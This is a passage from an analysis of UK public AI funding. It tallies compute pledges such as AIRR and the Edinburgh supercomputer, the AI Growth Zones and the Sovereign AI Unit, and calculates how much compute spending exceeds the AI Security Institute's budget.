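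AI exaFLOPS measure speed on the short, imprecise numbers, often of 8 bits, that AI models can run on. Chips handle these much faster than the 64-bit numbers in the standard supercomputer test. Isambard-AI's builders advertised about 21 exaFLOPS for AI work, but the machine reaches about 0.22 on the 64-bit test. An AIRR of 420 AI exaFLOPS would therefore not be 420 times as powerful as the exascale machine that Labour cancelled.

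Because Isambard-AI accounts for almost all of the starting 21, it cannot count as progress towards 420. The UK government nonetheless cited its launch in the January 2026 progress report as evidence that ministers were "already making good" on the expansion. The launch was an achievement, but it completed a machine that Sunak's government had ordered.

A percentage or a multiple for one site can mislead. If, for example, Cambridge supplied 1 of the original 21 AI exaFLOPS and a new machine raised this to 6, Cambridge's capacity would grow sixfold, but the national total would rise only 24%, from 21 to 26. The government would have added 5 of the 399 exaFLOPS it needs to add, or a little over 1%.

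The target also depends on computing power becoming much cheaper. AIRR's first stage cost £250 million for 21 AI exaFLOPS. At the same price, the other 399 would cost £4.75 billion. With £1 billion, each pound has to buy nearly five times as much capacity as it did in the first stage. A price fall that large is plausible for AI chips over several years, and buying late in the decade makes it more likely. If some of the money pays for buildings, electricity or staff, chip prices have to fall further.

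Counting less precise calculations would make it easier to reach 420 exaFLOPs on paper. DSIT defined an exaFLOP by the number of calculations per second, without specifying their precision, and many newer AI chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers at about twice their 8-bit speed. If officials counted the old machines at 8-bit precision and the new ones at 4-bit, capacity would appear to grow by about twice as much as it had for users who need the greater precision. Checking the target in 2030 would therefore require figures for the old and new machines at the same precision.

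### What existed by December 2026

The table below groups the main compute pledges by status. Adding the sums could count some money twice, because the Cambridge expansion may come out of one of the larger budgets.

| Pledge | Sum | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AIRR's first stage: Isambard-AI and Dawn | About £250m | Opened; Dawn may since have closed |
| Exascale machine in Edinburgh | £800m | Cancelled in August 2024 |
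| Further AIRR money from 2023 | £500m | Cancelled in August 2024 |
| AIRR expansion in Cambridge: Zenith | £36m | Running |
| Cloud computing for AIRR | Up to £250m | Promised |
| New national supercomputer in Edinburgh | Up to £750m | Building under construction; no supplier chosen for the computer |
| New AIRR supercomputer | £750m | £146.8m contracted; the rest promised |

Cambridge was the quickest success. The University of Cambridge announced £36 million to raise AIRR's capacity there sixfold by spring 2026, and in June it officially launched the new machine, Zenith, which DSIT and UKRI paid for. It is less clear whether Zenith adds to the existing machine, Dawn, or replaces it. Cambridge University Hospitals described Zenith as replacing Dawn, but at the end of July DSIT still listed Dawn as part of AIRR and described Zenith as further capacity. If Dawn has closed, its capacity has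 to be subtracted from the total.

The Edinburgh supercomputer is about a year behind schedule. In July 2025, DSIT planned for it to come online in early 2027. According to the autumn newsletter of EPCC (2026), the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, purchasing opened only at the end of July 2026. Nation.Cymru's *UK to put £750m towards supercomputer* had reported in June that Reeves was promising it would begin soon. EPCC expects to announce the supplier in early 2027 and to start the service in the first quarter of 2028.

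Construction is further along than the purchase of the computer. In September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed the beam that completed the building's frame, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026). The builders had contracts by that month, but nobody had signed the supplier's contract, which will probably account for most of the £750 million. The project will raise the computer room's power supply from 6 to 30 megawatts, of which 24 are for the supercomputer.

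Archer2 closed in November 2026, according to EPCC's timeline, more than a year before its successor is due. EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, called UKRI's decision to close it so early inexplicable. He is not a neutral judge, because EPCC hosted Archer2, but the dates support his complaint. The gap is also hard to reconcile with DSIT's undertaking in the Roadmap to fund national systems in a way that would prevent such "cliff-edges". The UK has more public computing power for AI than in 2024, but for now it has less for the scientists who relied on Archer2.

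The other large machine is for AIRR and still has no name. Ministers announced it in June 2026 as part of a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, in the press release *A decisive shift to power British AI*. Its budget is £750 million, the same as Edinburgh's, so the two are easy to confuse. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice inviting organisations to host the machine, allocates £150 million to an advance commitment to buy new kinds of chip, £250 million to further specialised hardware, and £350 million to conventional equipment and the data centre.

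This £750 million is probably the same money as the Roadmap's "about £750 million" for expanding AIRR from 2027. The amount and purpose match, and DSIT described the machine as a continuation of the AIRR expansion programme. If so, adding the £1.1 billion hardware plan to the Roadmap's £2 billion counts the £750 million twice and gives £3.1 billion, when the true total would be at most £2.35 billion. DSIT has not explicitly confirmed the overlap, so the cautious choice is to leave the machine out of any total that already includes the Roadmap.

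The figure of £250 million can also be confusing because it appears in four places: the cost of AIRR's first stage, the Roadmap's figure for AIRR from 2025, the maximum for AIRR's cloud service, and part of the new machine's budget. The Roadmap's figure and the cloud money are probably the same, because DSIT planned to buy cloud computing in that phase. The cost of the first stage is separate, since Isambard-AI and Dawn came before the Roadmap's £2 billion. The £250 million for the new machine's specialised hardware is part of its £750 million budget.

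In late July DSIT was still asking who might host the new AIRR machine, and warned that the exercise did not commit the department to any funding. The first part, which needs up to 10 megawatts, should start operating in early 2028, and the full machine in 2029-30. A one-year delay like Edinburgh's could push much of the twentyfold expansion past the 2030 deadline.

DSIT had planned to award the first £150 million in summer 2026. Its successor, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, awarded the contracts on 7 December, according to its *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). They are worth £146.8 million and go to Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026). About a fifth of the machine's budget is therefore now contracted rather than only promised.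 The purchase also subsidises young British chip companies. Their new designs carry a higher risk of arriving late or performing poorly, so the government may get less computing power for this money than it would from an established supplier.

### The October 2026 Budget and the pressure on capacity

Healey's October 2026 Budget cut departments' capital budgets by 1% from 2027-28 to 2029-30, on top of an earlier 1% cut over four years to pay for defence. Coe (2026), in *The Budget*, estimates that the two cuts will take about £1 billion from the business department's £62 billion capital budget, which funds the compute commitments. If compute took a proportionate share, the £2 billion programme would lose about £32 million. The department could protect the supercomputers entirely or cut their funding by much more, and Coe does not expect the details before the next Spending Review in 2027.

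HM Treasury's pre-Budget announcement also promised investment in AI chip design in Edinburgh. That money does not belong in the supercomputer's total. The Budget's "Policy Decisions" chapter is the place to check for any new sum for AIRR or the Edinburgh machine, as it is for the institute's £120 million.

The most detailed findings so far on the programme's overall progress come from consultants the government hired. London Economics found that AIRR had enough capacity for its users during the first stage, but that demand was nearing the limit as the Sovereign AI Unit gave companies access. A companion report estimated that public AI compute returns £6 for every £1 spent. Both studies are useful, but the department that pays for the machines commissioned them, and a forecast of economic benefits doesn't show whether projects are on time and within budget. On that question, findings from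 a select committee or the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, would carry more weight.

Another firm, Technopolis, gave the department a forecast of UK compute demand. According to Salmon, Technopolis estimated that the UK uses the equivalent of 33 to 40 billion hours a year on Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. Demand would grow roughly thirtyfold, so public machines would meet a smaller share of it even if AIRR reached its target on time.

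The starting figure is somewhat doubtful. Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips, each broadly comparable to an H100, could supply about 48 million hours if they ran continuously for a year (5,448 × 8,760). That is only about 0.1% of Technopolis's estimate of current use, yet the firm also estimates that national facilities meet around 15% of the UK's demand for advanced computing. The two estimates can hardly describe the same total. The 15% may reflect a survey that probably over-represented existing users of the national machines, as Technopolis acknowledges. The forecast is reasonable evidence that demand will grow faster than AIRR, but not a sound basis for calculating how much public compute the UK needs.

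## How much of the Action Plan and the AI Growth Zones is public money

The government set aside a little over £2 billion of public money for the Action Plan in the June 2025 Spending Review, including £240 million for the institute. The headline figure for the five AI Growth Zones is £28.2 billion, but nearly all of that is investment ministers expect from companies. Direct government grants to the zones come to £25 million.

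An announced sum is public spending if a department pays it, whether for a grant, a purchase or a stake in a company. If a company pays, the sum is private investment, even when a minister announces it. The government can also help a developer without paying anything, for example by speeding up planning permission. Some totals combine public money with money from other sources. In the Spending Review, HM Treasury promised up to £600 million for a health data service in Cambridge "in partnership with" the Wellcome Trust, a charity, so the public share must be smaller than £600 million.

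### What the £2 billion contains

In paragraph 5.109 of the Spending Review, HM Treasury listed four items within the £2 billion but gave figures for only three.

| Item in paragraph 5.109 | Sum |
|---|---|
| Twentyfold expansion of AIRR | No figure |
| Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500m |
| Tech Expert programme: university AI courses and scholarships | £48m |
| The institute | £240m |
| Left over for AIRR and everything else, by subtraction | At least £1,212m |

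The three figures add up to £788 million, so the Spending Review gives no breakdown for about 61% of the £2 billion. The Compute Roadmap's £1 billion or more for AIRR accounts for most of that 61%, leaving roughly £200 million for every other part of the Action Plan. The remainder is larger if DSIT spent some of the AIRR money in 2025-26, before the review period began, because less of it then came out of the £2 billion.

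Several smaller programmes could account for the remaining £200 million. In its January 2026 progress report, the UK government committed £187 million to TechFirst, a national technology skills programme. The £48 million Tech Expert programme is probably part of TechFirst, whose other parts have similar names, such as TechGrad and TechLocal. If the other £139 million also came from the Action Plan's budget, it would make up about two-thirds of the £200 million. The report also includes an £11 million fund for firms that check whether AI systems are safe and reliable. It does not identify the budget for TechFirst or the fund, so adding them to the £2 billion could count the same money twice.

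The Action Plan's £2 billion excludes the Edinburgh supercomputer, which HM Treasury listed separately in paragraph 5.108, among DSIT's research budgets. The £2 billion can therefore be combined with the Compute Roadmap's "up to £2 billion". Both include roughly £1 billion for AIRR, so the combined total is about £3 billion rather than £4 billion, made up of £2 billion for the Action Plan, £750 million for Edinburgh and up to £250 million for the Roadmap's software, skills and other support.

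Digital government is a harder case, but it is better to leave it out of the Action Plan's total and note the omission. The Spending Review gave DSIT up to £1.9 billion for it, including a £1.2 billion increase on earlier plans (paragraph 5.111). The money pays for AI tools in public services, a GOV.UK app and the replacement of old computer systems. There is an argument for including the cost of the AI tools, because ministers counted those for councils and the civil service as achievements of the Action Plan in the progress report. But the Spending Review does not separate AI from the rest, and including all £1.9 billion would nearly double the total with spending that is mostly ordinary government IT.

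The UK government reported in January 2026 that it had met 38 of the Action Plan's 50 recommendations. This count does not measure spending either, because some recommendations require a supercomputer and others only new guidance.

### The Sovereign AI Unit

The unit's "up to £500 million" appeared in at least four announcements between June 2025 and March 2026. In March 2026, the UK government's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices* included it in a package for AI and quantum technology. The announcements almost certainly refer to the same money, since the purpose and amount match each time.

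The first clear increase came in October 2026, when HM Treasury promised the Sovereign AI Fund "an additional £60 million" to invest in British AI companies. If this is on top of the original money, the fund's maximum rises by 12%, to £560 million. The AI Security Institute received twice as much new money in the same package, though its existing funding was much smaller.

The source of funding for the £100 million competition of August 2026 is less clear. The UK government presented it as part of Sovereign AI's support for British firms, and the money could come from the unit's £500 million or from a separate budget. Leaving the competition out of a total that already includes the unit avoids double counting and understates the total by at most £100 million.

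When the unit buys shares in a company, the government may later sell them. If it paid £10 million for shares and sold them five years later for £8 million, it would lose £2 million, before allowing for inflation. The institute spends its money on researchers and experiments and gets none of it back. Comparing cash budgets therefore probably overstates what the growth side will eventually cost taxpayers, although investments in young companies often fail completely.

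The Treasury records loans and share purchases as "financial transactions", a separate line within capital spending. In the Spending Review, it gave DSIT £0.2 billion to £0.3 billion a year for these, or about £0.9 billion over the review period. The unit's share purchases would normally belong on that line, but its other work would not. For example, it provided £8 million to start a dataset for AI drug discovery, and it gives researchers and start-ups free time on public supercomputers. That computing time is already in the AIRR budget.

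Several public budgets can support the same company. In November 2026, the Sovereign AI Unit and the British Business Bank announced an investment in Fractile, which designs AI chips in Bristol and London (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). The following month, Fractile was one of three firms to win contracts for the new AIRR machine, so the government is now both its investor and its customer. The bank is state-owned, so its part of the investment is public money. That money comes from the bank's own £2.9 billion capital budget, which serves companies of all kinds, not from the unit's £500 million.

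### The AI Growth Zones

By January 2026 the government had designated two zones in England, two in Wales and one in Scotland.

| Zone | Designated | Site and power | Public support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culham, Oxfordshire | January 2025 | UK Atomic Energy Authority site; 100 megawatts at first, perhaps 500 later | £5m |
| North East England | By January 2026 | In a region with electricity discounts | £5m and the discount |
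| North Wales | By January 2026 | Near planned small nuclear reactors | £5m |
| South Wales | November 2025 | Newport to Bridgend, including a former Ford engine plant | £5m |
| Lanarkshire, Scotland | By January 2026 | New local electricity grid | £5m and the discount |

According to BusinessCloud, the government planned the £5 million for each zone to help local businesses adopt AI and to train local workers, so it is not a subsidy for building data centres. The total for all five zones is £25 million, which could fit within the unexplained £200 million of Action Plan money.

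In the progress report, the UK government credited the five zones with "generating £28.2 billion in investment" and more than 15,000 jobs. It did not break the total down by zone. According to techUK's *New package puts AI at the heart of “national renewal”*, South Wales accounts for £10 billion, which leaves £18.2 billion for the other four. Partners in South Wales include Microsoft and the data-centre company Vantage.

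"Generating" is too strong a word for most of this money. techUK described the £10 billion for South Wales as investment the zone was "expected to unlock" over the next decade. In their introduction to the progress report, ministers listed moving the zones "from designation to delivery" among the work still to do. The £10 billion is also not directly comparable with the institute's £240 million, because it is private investment and the decade extends well beyond the review period. Spread evenly over ten years, the South Wales money would be £1 billion a year, but large building projects rarely spend evenly.

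It is also unclear how much of the investment the zones caused. Companies are building data centres in many countries without growth zones, and some of these projects might have gone ahead anyway. The £5 million grants cannot be the main cause, because companies would be investing £1,128 for every £1 of grant (£28.2 billion divided by £25 million). For comparison, the then technology secretary, Liz Kendall (2025), told MPs that DSIT hoped its R&D Missions Accelerator Programme would attract £1.5 billion of private money with £500 million of public money, or £3 for every £1. Any effect the zones had on companies' decisions must have come mainly through planning, electricity and grid connections.

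### Help that is not a grant

A large data centre can use as much electricity as a town, so a developer with land and money may still wait years for a grid connection. In the zones, the government's AI Growth Zone Delivery Unit acts as a broker between developers, electricity suppliers, planning authorities and future customers. The unit's staff cost public money, but most of the benefit to a developer is the time saved, and there is no sound way to express that as an amount of public spending.

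Electricity discounts are different because somebody has to pay for them. The UK government offers them to zones in Scotland and North East England, but the progress report gives neither the rate nor the total cost. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours (100 × 8,760 hours). A discount of £10 per megawatt-hour, chosen here only as an example, would be worth £8.8 million a year, more than the zone's £5 million grant. For a 500-megawatt site, it would be worth £44 million a year, or £175 million over four years, which is nearly three-quarters as much as the institute's original £240 million.

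The electricity discount is public spending if the Treasury reimburses suppliers for it. If suppliers recover it from other customers instead, households and businesses pay through their bills and the cost doesn't appear in any department's budget. Savings elsewhere could also offset part of the cost. Scotland often has more wind power than the grid can carry south, and the system operator then pays wind farms to switch off. A data centre that uses the power locally reduces those payments, which would explain why the discounts are for Scotland and the North East and not for Culham.

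In *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), since published with the October Budget, HM Treasury says it expects data centres in general to cover any energy costs they create, so that households do not pay for them. It only encourages most developers to meet the covenant's tests, but to qualify for additional government help, "strategic" data centres must meet them and agree to invest in the surrounding area. The expectation about energy costs is hard to reconcile with a discount that other customers pay for, but consistent with one financed by savings on the grid.

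Developers are still far short of the 6 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity that HM Treasury, in the Covenant, estimated the UK will need by 2030. Six gigawatts is equivalent to 60 sites of Culham's initial size, or 12 of its possible full size. In the Budget, Healey promised faster electricity connections for data centres, but the next day *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* (Koopman, 2026) reported that projects were getting stuck in planning.

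The status of each zone's investment matters more than its headline total. A project with planning permission, a dated grid connection and a signed building contract is much more likely to go ahead than one with only a minister's announcement. Readers can check planning permission in the local council's register and look for the other two in company announcements and accounts. If an investor pauses or withdraws, its share should come out of the total, because the government's January figure will not change automatically.

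The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked how DSIT would measure private investment linked to public spending on AI. Kendall replied in December 2025 with general indicators for research programmes, including patents, productivity, jobs and "private sector investment generated", but gave no figure or method specific to AI. Without either, the £28.2 billion is best read as the total that companies plan to invest.

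### UKRI's £1.6 billion

UKRI plans to spend a record £1.6 billion on AI between 2026 and 2030, according to the UK government press release *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That is about 4% of its £38.6 billion budget for the period. The plans range from basic mathematics to medical uses. According to the press release, UKRI's budget also includes other AI spending beyond the £1.6 billion.

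This money partly overlaps with the Action Plan's £2 billion. The UK government said the £1.6 billion includes work UKRI will do on behalf of DSIT, the department that held the Action Plan money. The £36 million Cambridge upgrade is one example, because AIRR's expansion is the first item in paragraph 5.109. Up to £137 million for DSIT's AI for Science Strategy, which ministers had already announced in November 2025, may also overlap.

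The two sums total £3.6 billion if they do not overlap. The size of the overlap is unknown, but it can be at most £1.26 billion. That would be the case if UKRI were delivering everything in the £2 billion except the institute's £240 million and the Sovereign AI Unit's £500 million, which have their own organisations. The combined total is therefore between about £2.3 billion and £3.6 billion, a range too wide to be useful in a headline comparison.

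Another reason to keep UKRI's money separate is that its AI strategy has "responsible and trustworthy AI" as one of six priorities, and some of that research may resemble the projects the institute supports. Counting all £1.6 billion as growth spending would therefore include some safety research.

### The packages of 2026

Ministers announced two further AI packages in 2026. The June package was worth £1.3 billion, made up of the £1.1 billion hardware plan and £200 million to help organisations adopt AI (Stan, 2026, *UK commits £1.3bn to AI hardware, skills, and justice reform*). The hardware plan includes the £750 million AIRR machine, which probably comes from the Compute Roadmap's budget. If so, at most £550 million of the June package is new. Even this may include older money, because ministers had already promised in the 2025 Budget to expand a programme that helps businesses adopt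 AI.

BusinessCloud reported that in November 2025 the government promised up to £100 million for an "advance market commitment", under which it would buy new British chips if they work. This looks like an earlier, smaller version of the hardware plan's £150 million commitment to buy chips, which is in the AIRR machine's budget. Only the £150 million should therefore be counted, as part of the £750 million.

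The October 2026 package was worth more than £700 million, according to Koopman's Budget-day report, but most of that was for the institute and other security measures. The largest growth item with a published sum was £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund. Another £18 million will pay for a chip design academy, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh to host £18m UK Advanced Chip Design Academy*. HM Treasury also announced an AI Centre of Excellence in Manchester without giving its cost.

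The two growth items come to £78 million, about 11% of the package. Adding the whole £700 million to the Action Plan would count the institute's own increase as growth spending. The £10 million a year for studying AI's effect on jobs should stay out of both totals, because it funds research into a risk of AI that concerns the labour market rather than the safety of the models.

### What to count

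The Action Plan's £2 billion includes £240 million for the institute, leaving £1.76 billion. Adding the two October items brings growth funding to about £1.84 billion, or £2.59 billion with the Edinburgh supercomputer. Both totals include "up to" sums at their maximum. The table shows how to handle each item.

| Item | Sum | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRR expansion | Over £1bn | Include | Public spending, within the £2bn |
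| Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500m, plus £60m | Include as a maximum | Public money, though shares may be resold |
| Tech Expert programme | £48m | Include, except in a compute-only comparison | Within the £2bn, but pays for skills |
| Rest of the £2bn | About £200m | Include, except in a compute-only comparison | Public money with no published breakdown |
| The institute | £240m | Exclude from the growth side | It is the other side of the comparison |
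| Edinburgh supercomputer | Up to £750m | Include if comparing all compute | Public spending, outside the £2bn |
| Chip design academy | £18m | Include | New growth spending in October 2026 |
| Grants to Growth Zones | £25m | Do not add to the £2bn | Probably already in it |
| Growth Zone electricity discounts | Cost depends on rate and use | Report separately | Taxpayers, other customers or grid savings could cover them |
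| Planning and grid help | No sum | Exclude | Valuable to developers, but not a payment |
| Growth Zone investment | £28.2bn | Exclude | Private, and mostly still planned |
| UKRI's AI budget | £1.6bn | Report separately | Partly overlaps with the £2bn |
| June 2026 package, without the AIRR machine | Up to £550m | Report separately | May include earlier money |
| Competition for public-service AI | £100m | Report separately | May come from the Sovereign AI Unit |
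| Digital government | Up to £1.9bn | Exclude | Mixes AI with ordinary IT |

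## How to put both sides on one basis and calculate the gap

Under the plans of summer 2025, the government committed about £7.30 to public supercomputers for every £1 it gave the institute over the four years from 2026-27 to 2029-30. The additional £120 million of October 2026 lowers this to about £4.90 if the institute receives all of it by March 2030. This gap ratio is the money committed to compute, or to another stated set of AI growth programmes, divided by the institute's money for the same years. Calculating it involves fixing the years, removing double counting, choosing the programmes, dividing, and stating the range.

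### Fix the years

The review period is the best basis because the institute has a published allocation for each of the period's four years, £240 million in all. The main compute commitments are over £1 billion for AIRR and up to £750 million for the Edinburgh supercomputer, or about £1,750 million together. DSIT promised this money "between now and 2030" in the Compute Roadmap of July 2025, so some of it could fall outside the review period, in 2025-26 or after March 2030.

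The early spending is probably small. The clearest candidate is the £36 million for the Zenith supercomputer in Cambridge. If that money came from the AIRR budget and the government paid all of it before April 2026, the compute total for the review period falls to £1,714 million and the ratio falls from 7.3 to 7.1. The other way to match the years is to add 2025-26 to the institute's side, which raises its total to £306 million and lowers the ratio to 5.7. That is the worse choice because it adds a whole year of the institute's budget to match a few months of compute spending.

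Inflation barely changes the ratio because it reduces the value of both sides. It has a slight effect because compute spending rises over the period while the institute's allocation stays flat. If compute spending grew from £300 million in the first year to £550 million in the last, adjusting both sides for 2% inflation would change the ratio only from 7.29 to 7.26.

A four-year ratio does not show how the gap changes from year to year. DSIT expected to invest over £300 million in AIRR in 2029, five times the institute's original annual allocation of £60 million. If AIRR receives £1 billion in total, that leaves an average of £233 million for each of the other three years, or 3.9 times the institute's allocation. Calculating the gap for a particular year requires that year's figures on both sides, and DSIT has published few annual figures for compute.

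### Remove the double counting

The £2 billion that the Spending Review gave the Action Plan includes the institute's £240 million, as Civil Service World reported. Subtracting the £240 million leaves £1,760 million, which is 7.3 times the institute's funding. Without the subtraction, the ratio is 8.3. Leaving the institute's money in the total always raises the ratio by 1, because the institute's funding divided by itself is 1. The mistake matters more when the gap is narrow, because a true ratio of 2 would appear as 3.

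The Compute Roadmap's "up to £2 billion" is a different total from the Action Plan's £2 billion, although both include AIRR. Dividing either by £240 million gives 8.3. That ratio is fair for the Roadmap, whose total excludes the institute's budget, but wrong for the Action Plan, whose total includes it.

The combined programmes come to about £2.76 billion, which is 11.5 times the institute's budget of £240 million. Simply adding the two totals gives £4 billion and a ratio of 16.7, but that sum counts AIRR's £1 billion twice and includes the institute's budget on the growth side.

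The UK government's 2026 plan for the digital and technology sector includes a third "up to £2 billion", this time for quantum technology, including a commitment to buy large quantum computers in the early 2030s. Although this is public money and partly for computers, it doesn't belong in the compute total, because the purchases would come after the review period and the rest of the money pays for quantum research and skills. Adding it to AIRR and Edinburgh would more than double the ratio, to 15.6.

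Repeated announcements can have the same effect. *UK Budget 2026* (Chapman, 2026) reproduces a Spectator post reporting that the Chancellor was announcing a "sovereign AI unit" in the October Budget. The government had already funded the unit in the June 2025 Spending Review, and the new money for its investment fund was £60 million. Counting the whole unit as new would add another £500 million and raise the June 2025 ratio by about 2.

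### Choose the programmes

Which programmes to count on the growth side depends on the question. For public money spent on AI supercomputers alone, the growth side is AIRR's £1 billion and the ratio is 4.2. Adding the Edinburgh machine, which will mainly serve general science, raises the ratio to 7.3. For everything in the Action Plan's budget except the institute, the ratio is also 7.3, and adding Edinburgh raises it to 10.5.

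Both calculations give 7.3 by coincidence, so neither result confirms the other. Both include AIRR's £1 billion, but the compute calculation adds £750 million for Edinburgh, while the Action Plan calculation adds £760 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, skills and programmes without a published breakdown. If ministers cancelled the Edinburgh machine, the compute ratio would fall to 4.2 and the Action Plan ratio would stay at 7.3.

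AIRR plus Edinburgh is the better choice for a headline figure. Both have published sums and pay for something the public can later check, and neither depends on how much the Sovereign AI Unit invests. However, this figure counts the Edinburgh machine, which is for general science, as AI spending. Anyone who objects to that can use 4.2 and name AIRR as the only programme.

### Divide, and state the range

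The Action Plan's £2 billion covers four years and includes the institute's own budget, so dividing it by the institute's £60 million for one year greatly overstates the gap, at 33 to 1. Using four years for both lowers the ratio to 8.3 to 1, and subtracting the institute's budget from the £2 billion lowers it to 7.3 to 1. The institute's website advertises £66 million "per financial year", which makes it easy to repeat the mistake by dividing £2 billion by that figure and getting 30 to 1.

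Under the plans of summer 2025, the ratio can fairly be put at about 7, or between 4 and 10.5 depending on the programmes included. This range does not allow for money that the government promised but may not spend. The £1,750 million for compute adds a minimum ("over £1 billion") to a maximum ("up to £750 million"), so the actual total could be higher or lower. If half the cost of the new £750 million AIRR machine slipped past March 2030, that delay alone would lower the ratio to 5.7. On the broader Action Plan measure, the ratio would fall from 7.3 to 6.3 if the Sovereign AI Unit invested only half of its maximum.

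It also helps to give the gap in pounds, because the institute's budget is so much smaller that a modest sum changes the ratio a great deal. Compute funding exceeded the institute's by £1,510 million under the 2025 plans, and exceeds it by £1,390 million if the institute gets another £120 million by March 2030. That addition cuts the ratio by a third but the difference in pounds by only 8%.

### The ratio at five dates

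The table applies the same method to earlier and later commitments. Its compute figures are for AIRR and the national supercomputer planned at the time.

| Date | Compute | Institute | Ratio | Main assumption | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £900m | £100m | 9 | All the Taskforce's money was for safety | Very weak |
| End of 2023, all pledges | £1,600m | £100m | 16 | The years need not match | Very weak |
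| End of 2023, spending to March 2025 | £550m | £100m | 5.5 | The exascale machine cost nothing before April 2025 | Weak |
| August 2024 | £300m | £100m | 3 | The £100m lasted until March 2025 | Weak |
| June 2025 | £1,750m | £240m | 7.3 | AIRR's sum, published in July, was already planned | Fairly strong |
| October 2026, £120m by March 2030 | £1,750m | £360m | 4.9 | No new compute money | Moderate |
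| October 2026, £120m over five years | £1,750m | £312m | 5.6 | No new compute money | Moderate |

The first four rows are weak mainly because nobody has published the institute's annual budgets for the years before 2025-26. Only the 2025 and 2026 rows are good enough to quote without a warning.

The April 2023 ratio of 9 compares £900 million for machines that would take years to build with £100 million for the Taskforce. The £100 million had no end date and was not yet mainly for safety, so the ratio compares two kinds of growth spending over different periods. If only half of the Taskforce's money eventually reached safety work, the ratio of machine spending to safety spending would be 18.

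By the end of 2023, ministers had promised about £1.6 billion for compute, or 16 times the institute's funding. Using the Chancellor's total of "more than £1.5 billion" gives a ratio of 15. Both ratios are much too high to describe policy accurately, because they divide compute spending that would have continued well past 2025 by roughly two years of the institute's funding.

There are two ways to correct this, and with either one the gap in late 2023 was probably nearer 5 times than 16. The first counts only compute money for 2023-24 and 2024-25. That includes AIRR's £300 million and, if Hunt's £500 million was split evenly between its two years, another £250 million. The total of £550 million is 5.5 times the institute's £100 million. The second counts the institute's funding for the rest of the decade too, because DSIT promised in November 2023 to keep paying the 2024-25 amount each year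 until then. If that amount was £50 million, the institute could expect £350 million by March 2030, and £1.6 billion is 4.6 times as much.

After Labour shelved £1.3 billion of compute in August 2024, £300 million remained and the ratio was 3. If AIRR's first stage is counted at its eventual cost of £250 million, the ratio is 2.5. The right comparison for this row is the 5.5, which covers the same years. Comparing it with the 16 would suggest that the cancellation closed four-fifths of the gap, but most of that fall comes from counting different years.

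The June 2025 figure is the firmest because the Spending Review set budgets for both sides together. Its main weakness is that HM Treasury gave no sum for AIRR there, so the calculation needs DSIT's figure from the following month.

For October 2026, the ratio depends on when the AI Security Institute receives its £120 million. HM Treasury gave no years for the money, but another item in the same package did have a period. According to *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026), the AI Economics Institute gets £23 million over three years. Three years from April 2027 would end in March 2030, when the review period also ends. If the AI Security Institute's money covers the same three years, all of it counts and the ratio is 4.9. This is only a hint, since items in one Budget can cover different periods.

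There is better evidence that the package contains little or no new money for public supercomputers. Koopman put its total at more than £700 million. The items with published sums almost fill that total:

- £120 million for the institute
- £359 million for other security measures
- £168 million for AI companies, chip design and local partnerships
- £53 million for research on AI and the economy, if the part promised at £10 million a year runs for three years.

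These add up to £700 million. "More than" allows for a somewhat higher total, but not for a project the size of the Edinburgh machine. Chapman describes the main measure for data centres as priority access to the electricity grid, which doesn't buy any public computing power.

The largest uncertainty about compute is whether the £750 million for the next AIRR machine is on top of the £1 billion already planned for AIRR. Ministers described the £750 million as "new" in *A decisive shift to power British AI* in June 2026. If it is additional, total compute is £2.5 billion and the October ratio is 6.9. It is more likely to be the same money, because the Compute Roadmap includes a matching amount for the same purpose. The 1% cuts to capital budgets would reduce the ratio only from 4.9 to about 4.8 if compute took a proportionate share.

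The October package also changes the broader measures. Besides the £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund and £18 million for the chip design academy, Stan lists £60 million for Sovereign AI's scheme to buy research and development from companies, and £30 million for local AI partnerships with mayors. Adding all £168 million to the rest of the Action Plan gives £1,928 million, or 5.4 times the institute's £360 million. Including Edinburgh raises the ratio to 7.4. The research and development scheme may overlap with the £100 million competition that opened in August. Leaving the scheme out lowers the ratio without Edinburgh from 5.4 to 5.2.

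Once the yearly figures are available, anyone can update the main ratio by adding new compute money to £1,750 million, adding the institute's new money up to March 2030 to £240 million, and dividing the first total by the second. Starting from 4.9, each further £100 million for compute raises the ratio by about 0.3, and each further £10 million for the institute lowers it by about 0.1. The plans for the later years may change again, since HM Treasury expects to hold the next spending review in 2027.

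### Computing time that no budget line shows

The institute has priority access to the public supercomputers, so it benefits from some of the money on the other side of the ratio. The UK government describes AIRR as free for researchers and companies. If the institute does not pay either, its £240 million excludes the value of this access, and the ratio overstates the difference in resources between safety research and other uses of AI.

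Including the access means estimating what share of AIRR the institute uses, adding the value of that share to its budget, and subtracting the same amount from compute so that the money isn't counted twice. DSIT has not published the share, so the percentages here are only examples. If the institute used 5% of AIRR, its share of the £1 billion would be £50 million, and the June 2025 ratio would fall from 7.3 to 5.9 (£1,700 million divided by £290 million). At 10% the ratio would be 4.9, about the same as when only the £120 million is included, and at 20% it would be 3.5. With the £120 million included as well, the ratios would be 4.1, 3.6 and 2.8.

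The institute may well use less than 10%. Much of its work is testing companies' models, which often run on the companies' own hardware, and testing usually takes far less computing time than developing new models. But the institute also does its own research on making AI systems safer, and experiments that involve training models could use a lot of computing time.

The access can also be valued at what the institute would pay to rent the same chips. Five per cent of Isambard-AI is about 272 chips, which could supply 2.4 million chip-hours a year if they ran continuously. At an illustrative price of £2 per chip-hour, that would cost £4.8 million, or 8% of the institute's original annual budget. This measures the institute's savings better than a share of AIRR's budget does, but that share better reflects how much public investment goes to safety work.

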